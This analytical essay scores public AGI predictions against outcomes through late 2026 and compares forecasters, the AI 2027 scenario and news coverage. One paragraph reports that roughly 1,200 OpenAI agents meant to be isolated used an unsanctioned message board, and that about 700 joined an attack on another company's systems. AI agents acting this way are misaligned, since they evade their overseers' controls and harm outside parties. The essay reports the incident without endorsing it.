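Taken literally, a claim is a hit only if what the speaker described happened by the date they gave. Five of the twelve claims have passed their deadlines, and none was a hit. Musk's claims from 2020 and April 2024 missed, as did Amodei's 90% claim. Altman's claim about agents and Amodei's about essentially all code also missed, though both men said "may", so a strict scorer would leave those two unscored. Musk's claims about 2029 and 2027 and Anthropic's about powerful AI are still open, and the other four have no date by which they could fail.

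The record is better if it includes predictions that came true late. The 90% prediction did so at Anthropic, and the forecast about agents did at some companies. Musk's April 2024 claim is arguable, because AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove but still makes mistakes that most adults wouldn't. His 2020 claim of AI "vastly smarter than humans" hasn't come true yet, and neither has Amodei's claim about essentially all code, at least outside the leading laboratories.

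A more generous rule gives credit if AI moved substantially towards what the speaker described. All twelve pass, but so would someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2090. That makes the rule nearly useless for telling good forecasters from bad ones.

Comparing how close rival forecasts came would be more informative than checking whether one deadline was met. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against the April 2024 claim and would have won, but the bet would have settled only whether AI reached the target by the end of 2025. If AGI arrives in 2028, a forecast of 2025 will have been wrong by three years and one of 2047 by nineteen, even though only the 2025 forecast will have missed its date by then.

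### Is powerful AI here yet?

Amodei's definition is detailed enough to check part by part. He illustrated "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" with proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch, so each of these has its own row below.

| Part of the 2024 definition | December 2026 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proves unsolved mathematical theorems | Met | Several famous problems solved in the autumn |
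| Writes difficult codebases from scratch | Partly met | Capable, but not reliable enough |
| Writes extremely good novels | Unmet | No novel that critics rank with the best |
| Outperforms Nobel winners in most relevant fields | Partly met | Clear in mathematics, not in biology or writing |
| Uses every interface of a remote worker, with more skill than the best humans | Partly met | Has the interfaces, but not the skill throughout |
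| Works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Hours and days, with some supervision |
| Controls robots, tools and laboratory equipment | Partly met | Works in demonstrations |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | Unmet | No public evidence of this scale |
| Copies work separately or together | Partly met | Hundreds have cooperated, not millions |

Mathematics is the strongest case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

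In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

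Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished progress by grind, which comes predictably from money and labour, from progress by insight, which doesn't. If AGI needed insights, they argued, its date would be very uncertain. The proofs of 2026 complicate this distinction, because a company that can run one model on 4,000 problems and solve some of them is producing insights by something that looks a lot like grind. This might make progress easier to predict than they thought, although not which problems a model will solve.

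The evidence in other fields is weaker. In biology, Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug found with AI. That is a real achievement, but one drug in trials isn't evidence of a virtual Nobel winner. In literature, Marcus was still citing Pulitzer-worthy novels in September as something the smartest people can write and machines can't. In programming, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gave its model's score as 49.1%, the highest in the comparison, on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's changes.

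AI can now work alone for much longer than it could a year ago. In January 2026, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One of Anthropic's models spent 60 hours finding a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). But a researcher worked with the model, whereas the definition describes an AI that does the task on its own, as a smart employee would.

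AI agents can cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had shared an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on another company's systems. Amodei presumably had a different kind of cooperation in mind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept. Nobody outside the companies can check whether any of them could run millions of copies of its best model at the required speed. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough for this around 2027.

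On these marks, AI in December 2026 meets one part of the definition, partly meets six and fails two. "Partly" covers a wide range, and another person could reasonably mark two or three rows differently. A bigger problem is that the definition describes a single AI model with all of these properties, so one company's theorem prover and another's robot don't together count as powerful AI.

No publicly known system meets the definition. Amodei's 2024 claim hasn't been proved wrong, because "could" commits him to very little. In its web summary, Anthropic claims that powerful AI will emerge by early 2027, which is only a few months away. If the company announces by then that it has succeeded, how much that means will depend largely on whether it uses the 2024 definition or a looser one.

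### Why lists of failed predictions give no hit rate

Several websites now collect AI predictions, but a success rate can't be calculated from lists that leave out successful predictions. Keenable's list has 44 predictions by 30 people, and includes only those that missed their deadlines. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) classifies predictions only as "falsified" or "open", so it has no category for those that come true. It also includes a 1970 forecast attributed to Minsky without mentioning that he denied making it.

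Counting each statement separately gives extra weight to people who repeat themselves. Musk has six entries on Keenable's list, more than anyone else, but four are about self-driving cars. His poor record on cars is some reason to doubt his dates for AGI, but the six entries are not six separate tests of his views on AGI.

Only two of the 44 misses were too pessimistic: the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess programs in the 1960s. This doesn't show that pessimists are nearly always right, because their predictions are harder to prove wrong. Someone who says that AGI is fifty years away can't miss a deadline until then, and "never" sets no deadline at all. The lists also leave out what sceptics got right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh,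 2014) examines five famous predictions, including Dreyfus's criticism of the AI methods of his day. Muehlhauser judges that criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

A list of dated AGI claims can mislead whether it includes hedged statements or leaves them out. Keenable includes some and admits that they are hard to grade. For example, it counts Shane Legg as having missed, though he gave a range of probabilities and the list grades only its early end. Leaving hedged statements out hides some good forecasts. In 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that GPT-5 showed tiny glimmers of new science and that there was "a chance" GPT-6 could "really do it". He was broadly right about where OpenAI's models were heading, although the big run of proofs came from unreleased models.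 A list of dated failures would have left that remark out whether or not it came true.

AI Forecast Ledger does record successes. In September 2026 it had 11 forecasts, of which five had settled and one had come true, and it reported this as 20%. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They aren't a random sample either, because the site chooses "the loudest public predictions". (The twelve claims in the table above have the same defect. They are there because they are well known, so their lack of hits by the letter says little about technologists' forecasts in general.)

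Its one successful prediction was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in a bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at only 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. Those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.71 and 0.85 (lower is better). Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but calling his forecast a hit makes it sound far more confident than it was.

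AI Forecast Ledger also classes one prediction as a failure on doubtful grounds. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This is a good reason to reject his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether the software was better than radiologists at reading scans, because hospitals can keep hiring people even when a machine outperforms them.

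To work out a real hit rate, someone would have to choose a group of speakers in advance and record every dated claim they made in a given year, including any hedges and probabilities. They would also have to decide what counts as success before finding out what happened.

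## How technologists' forecasts compare with those of other forecasters

Organisers of forecasting surveys choose their participants and define success in advance. Heads of AI companies rarely take part, so any comparison matches their interviews against other forecasters' questionnaire answers. The comparison is still worth making, because a forecaster who was wrong by a year looks much better when others were wrong by nearly thirty.

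### Todd's scoring of the last eighteen months

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups with what AI had done by October 2026. Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only by a little. Todd thinks that interpreting their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

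Several of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
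| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

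Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist missed by even more.

The survey in the last row, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its example of a major problem was a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

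The programming result is shakier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026, and 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately. But a reader pointed out under the article that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were thus wrong by about three problems. (Todd's figure of 53% is higher still. The problems on the platform change over time, so the two figures may not describe the same set.)

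Todd has a stake in this question, because he looks better if almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of buying into company hype. He does report and explain his own misses, though. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued.

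His rule of thumb for company leaders, which multiplies their predicted timelines by one to three, needs more care than his benchmark figures. It works well for Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, a level Anthropic reached in about seven months instead of six. But the rule gives Musk's 2020 claim about AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years until July 2035, which would have been little help to anyone planning in 2020. Amodei also had an advantage over a panellist, because he was partly predicting how his own staff would use his company's product.

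### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of those 38 questions concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

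| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

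Christiano's 8% for much the same Olympiad milestone was therefore typical of the experts, while Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, but experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less change than experts do in every field. That is usually sensible, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. But expecting less change worked badly for AI, which changed a great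 deal.

A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, about as badly as someone in the bottom 3% of the tournament. So a skilled forecaster's low estimate for AI is better than a random person's guess, even if such estimates have recently been too low. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

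### The enthusiasts who were right about benchmarks

People who already expected AGI soon did much better at forecasting benchmark results. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so their views were much closer to those of company leaders than to those of the public.

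| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
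| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the final result and the median from after it was around 10% above, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

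Even so, these forecasters did better than the LEAP panel on the same benchmark. They predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, answering months later with more information, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted lower scores. At least on this benchmark, forecasters who expected AGI soon predicted the next year's scores better than those with a good record on geopolitics.

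Their two largest errors were expecting AI companies to earn about half of what they did and expecting roughly three times as many Americans to worry about technology as actually did. They could also give ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it.

### Why the ranking depends on what is measured

These results don't give a single ranking of forecasters, because the same person can look like a believer in hype on one measure and a sceptic on another. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

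Benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies train their models to do well on such tasks. Revenue depends on whether customers find a model useful at its price and on how fast they change their habits. AI that falls well short of AGI can earn a great deal if it is very good at something people will pay for, such as programming. A company could also build AGI and keep it for its own research, in which case its sales would be little evidence of its progress for a while.

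The scores are a less direct test of forecasts about AGI itself. Epoch AI divided the survey's forecasters into those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The two groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well, and the later group's slight lead was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. They could therefore make identical, accurate forecasts for every benchmark without coming any closer to agreement about when AGI will arrive.

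How wrong a forecast looks also depends on whether the error is measured in percentage points or years. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was 62 percentage points below the 94% that AI reached in September. That result was close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030, but it came more than three years earlier. He also notes that a steady trend can take a score from 2% to 4% in the time it later takes to go from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore underestimate progress even if the trend never changes.

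### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of this period, was written as a story. It starts from the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and describes what that might look like. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI before founding the project, and his co-authors included Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

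"AI 2027" follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By the end of that year OpenBrain has a model that is very good at helping with AI research, and in early 2026 such models begin to automate coding. China then merges its AI projects to catch up. During 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The scenario has one ending in which people slow AI development and things go better, and another in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

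The year in *AI 2027*'s title was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander hinted at this on the day of publication, in the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the authors didn't display their medians prominently, and they added a note about the mode to the scenario's opening page only in November 2025. They also didn't think the story as a whole was likely. Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, that they had chosen what seemed most likely at each important point and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs develop.

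The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that both men had changed their dates many times before.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
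| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast changes in 2025 were small compared with earlier ones, but they made the news. At the end of December the authors published a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported it as a reprieve. The Guardian's headline was about a leading expert pushing back the date of AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc wrongly reported that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the authors as backpedaling.

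The AI Futures Project complained of three errors. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, although the two can differ within a single forecast, as when a forecaster considers 2028 the most likely year but puts the median at 2031. Several also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site showed Lifland's settings by default. The third error seems to be why The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

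The complaint is fair, but some of the coverage was accurate. The Independent correctly called 2027 the "most likely" year and quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines had been longer than that from the start. It also reported a delay of about three years, which is close to the change in the forecasters' medians, the proper comparison. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The group had also put the year in its title, so it was predictable that people would remember it.

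### How fast events ran against the scenario

The scenario contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare its pace with actual progress. If a quantity takes twelve months to reach a level that it reaches in nine months in the scenario, progress is at 75% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall figure at about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were behind, with the best model at 74.5% against a predicted 85% by mid-2025.

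At 65% of the predicted pace, events forecast for the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in December 2027. But the percentage depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first. Without that step, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

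In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. One reason for the change was that the length of task AI could handle seemed to be doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously assumed. Another was that he now thought an AI would qualify if it could do one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

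By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They thought its predictions about automated coding in early 2026 had held up very well, but those about China had not, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. Revenue was well above what the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

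The biggest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term describes an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

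They changed their minds because of a study by METR, an independent evaluator. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined test score 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later.

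Much depends on that guess. Under METR's other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The study also covered only one company, and the public version omitted the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 told its readers that the 80% was a subjective estimate, but its headline described a former OpenAI researcher as changing his position. Ten months earlier, eWeek's headline had similarly described him as rethinking the end of humanity.

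The forecasters moved their dates later when progress disappointed them and earlier when it didn't. Informative forecasters should update this way, and that holds whatever happens in 2027.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

The evidence suggests that company leaders have erred less than other forecasters in short-range forecasts of what AI can do. Amodei's forecast about his own company's code was off by about a month, while the median researcher's forecast about mathematics was off by 28 years. But these are different kinds of forecast. Leaders choose what to predict and rarely attach a probability, and people remember their boldest claims. Panellists have to answer whatever the organisers ask, including questions they have barely thought about.

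The comparison between superforecasters and experts is better supported, because both groups answered the same questions in the 2022 tournament. The experts did better on AI. Nobody has comparable answers from company heads, so when Todd places them ahead of the experts, he is giving a reasonable impression rather than a measurement.

Technology leaders have made some AGI forecasts that were clearly wrong, notably Musk's. Almost no forecasts from other groups have proved wrong, mostly because they gave later dates that haven't arrived yet.

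In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He also found it hard to tell how confident Anthropic was, since some of its statements seemed to imply a probability above 50% and others a lower one. Anthropic has never given a probability, so comparing the two forecasts requires assuming one. If Anthropic meant 60% and powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, its Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.36 and the researcher's less than 0.01. If powerful AI does arrive in time, Anthropic will score 0.16 and the researcher 0.88.

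In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Both groups will score almost perfectly, with little difference between them, if he doesn't. If he does, both will score badly, and the superforecasters will do slightly worse.

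## News coverage and opinion surveys

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that social media, traditional news and science communicators are among Americans' main sources of information about AI. Few people will have read Anthropic's letter to the White House or Amodei's essays, so the effect of these forecasts on the public depends partly on how journalists report them.

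### Whom journalists quote

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whom each article cited and whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. About three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. Only 17% cited a politician or official, and 4% cited an activist.

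Articles were much more favourable when everyone they cited had a stake in the AI product. These people included company staff and university researchers describing their own systems.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

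These figures don't prove that the sources made the articles favourable. A report on a new product tends to be positive and to quote the company that makes it, while a column about AI's failures may quote nobody. Articles that cited only people with a stake could also be critical. In The New York Times, 38% of them emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

Most articles contained no hype, and more expressed disappointment with AI than grand hopes for it. The grand hopes usually took up a sentence or two and came from the people developing the product. The terms AGI and superintelligence rarely appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, but such doubts weren't always a good guide to what would happen next. Less than a year before ChatGPT came out, a 2022 Wall Street Journal article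 reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations".

People who oppose the spread of AI, rather than doubt its abilities, got much less space. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen came to a similar conclusion about coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found plenty of worry, including comparisons with nuclear weapons, but also a recurring assumption that AI's impact was unavoidable. Magalhães thinks this assumption served the interests of large technology companies. Forecasts of near-term AGI fit easily into such coverage, because a newspaper can report the risks of AGI and debate when it will arrive without asking whether anyone has to build it.

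Coverage also differs between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride, optimism and almost no mention of risk. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which covers 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the institute's 2018 study of British coverage, in which nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

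### Whether reporters check the forecasts

Gary Marcus thinks that most reporters just repeat executives' predictions, a style he calls "CEO said a thing". In September 2026 he complained that the technology site The Information had reported Elon Musk's latest predictions about humanoid robots without evaluating them. It explained why Musk wanted to build the robots, but not how the dates he had predicted earlier had turned out. Marcus also wanted it to ask why Musk's errors so often favor his companies' share prices. He wrote that technology reporters rarely ask such questions, though political reporters ask them all the time.

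Marcus's complaint about an interview with Altman in TIME is weaker. Altman said he now thought the world might be on a short-term path to superintelligence, which he hadn't thought a year earlier. Marcus objected that thirteen months earlier Altman had been saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. But someone can believe that a model matches people with doctorates without believing that superintelligence is close, and Altman was openly describing a change of mind. A better follow-up question would have been how many of the "few thousand days" Altman mentioned in 2024 he now thought were left.

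Some journalists challenge executives. Marcus names Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, who questioned Musk, and Ronan Farrow, who questioned Altman for The New Yorker. Kahn contrasted Huang's statement that "we've achieved AGI" with research papers that contradicted it. Morris's 2024 article on Musk's forecast mentioned Musk's fundraising for xAI.

A contributor to Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, made the opposite complaint in December 2024, writing that most journalists dismiss AGI as a marketing stunt. The contributor feared that they were repeating the mistake they made with climate change, which they took seriously too late. Both complaints could be right, because a reporter who privately thinks AGI is a stunt can still write a quick story about what Musk said without checking the forecast or discussing it seriously.

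Neither critic counted articles, and the content analyses didn't record whether journalists mentioned an executive's past forecasts. For a proper count, researchers would collect every article in a chosen set of outlets that repeats an AGI forecast with a date. They would then record whether each article gives the speaker's definition, hedges, earlier predicted dates and financial interest, and whether it quotes a forecaster who disagrees. They should also check sceptics' track records, including Marcus's dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics.

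### When the public expects AGI

Several surveys have asked the public when very capable AI will arrive, but each described that AI differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In 2023 the Sentience Institute questioned a nationally representative US sample for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports responses from 1,026 of the 4,046 randomly chosen Swedes invited to take part between June and October 2024.

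Bryson Gillette's survey followed in autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the results. The most recent answers come from the eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes that wave.

| Survey | What people had to date | Public's answer |
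| --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% chance by 2028 (median) |
| US, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence", with no definition | 2 years away (median) |
| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as people | 13% said within ten years, 72% said never |
| US, 2025 | "Expert-level AI", after a description | 49% said within two years |
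| LEAP, 2026 | AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2037 (median) |

Many Americans already expected human-level AI soon in 2018, well before most of the recent claims. The combined forecast from that year's survey gave an even chance by 2026. AI researchers in an earlier survey had given 2061, though for a stricter definition. A poll that finds short timelines today is therefore weak evidence that Altman or Amodei persuaded anyone. Some of the 2018 answers may also have been guesses. The survey asked for the chance of human-level machines within 10, 20 and 50 years, and someone with no idea could reasonably answer near 50% for 10 years and give higher numbers for the longer periods.

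The AIMS respondents expected AGI in two years, but both "human-level" AI and superintelligence in five. Researchers usually treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing, so many respondents must have understood the terms differently. Some may have taken "general" to mean versatile, which already described ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined to learn how people interpreted them, so the forecasts are weak evidence of when people expect AI to have any particular ability.

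Definitions can also expose respondents to near-term predictions before they give their own. Before giving dates, Bryson Gillette's respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working" on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. But few agreed that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) wrongly describes the 49% who expected expert-level AI within two years as a majority. The 49% may include people who thought it had already arrived, because "Already exists" was one of the possible answers.

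The Swedes seem far more sceptical, but they were asked about a much higher standard. A machine that can do "all types of jobs" must be good at nursing and roofing as well as programming. Many Swedes still expected AI to have large effects. More of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%). About 28% also expected a very large rise in unemployment within ten years, twice as many as expected machines to be able to do every job by then.

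The order of the questions may have mattered too. The Swedish survey first asked whether such machines would ever exist, then asked only those who said yes for a date. Bryson Gillette offered "never" as an option alongside several dates, and very few people chose it.

Experts are just as sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about every job instead of every task made the predicted date 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for every task had moved by only 13 years since the previous year's survey, even though ChatGPT was released between the two.

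The wording of forecasting questions can even put the milestones in the wrong order. In late 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in October 2026, superintelligence about two years later, and full AGI in August 2032. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence about four years before full AGI. Each question had its own test, and the one for full AGI was especially demanding. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that it includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI.

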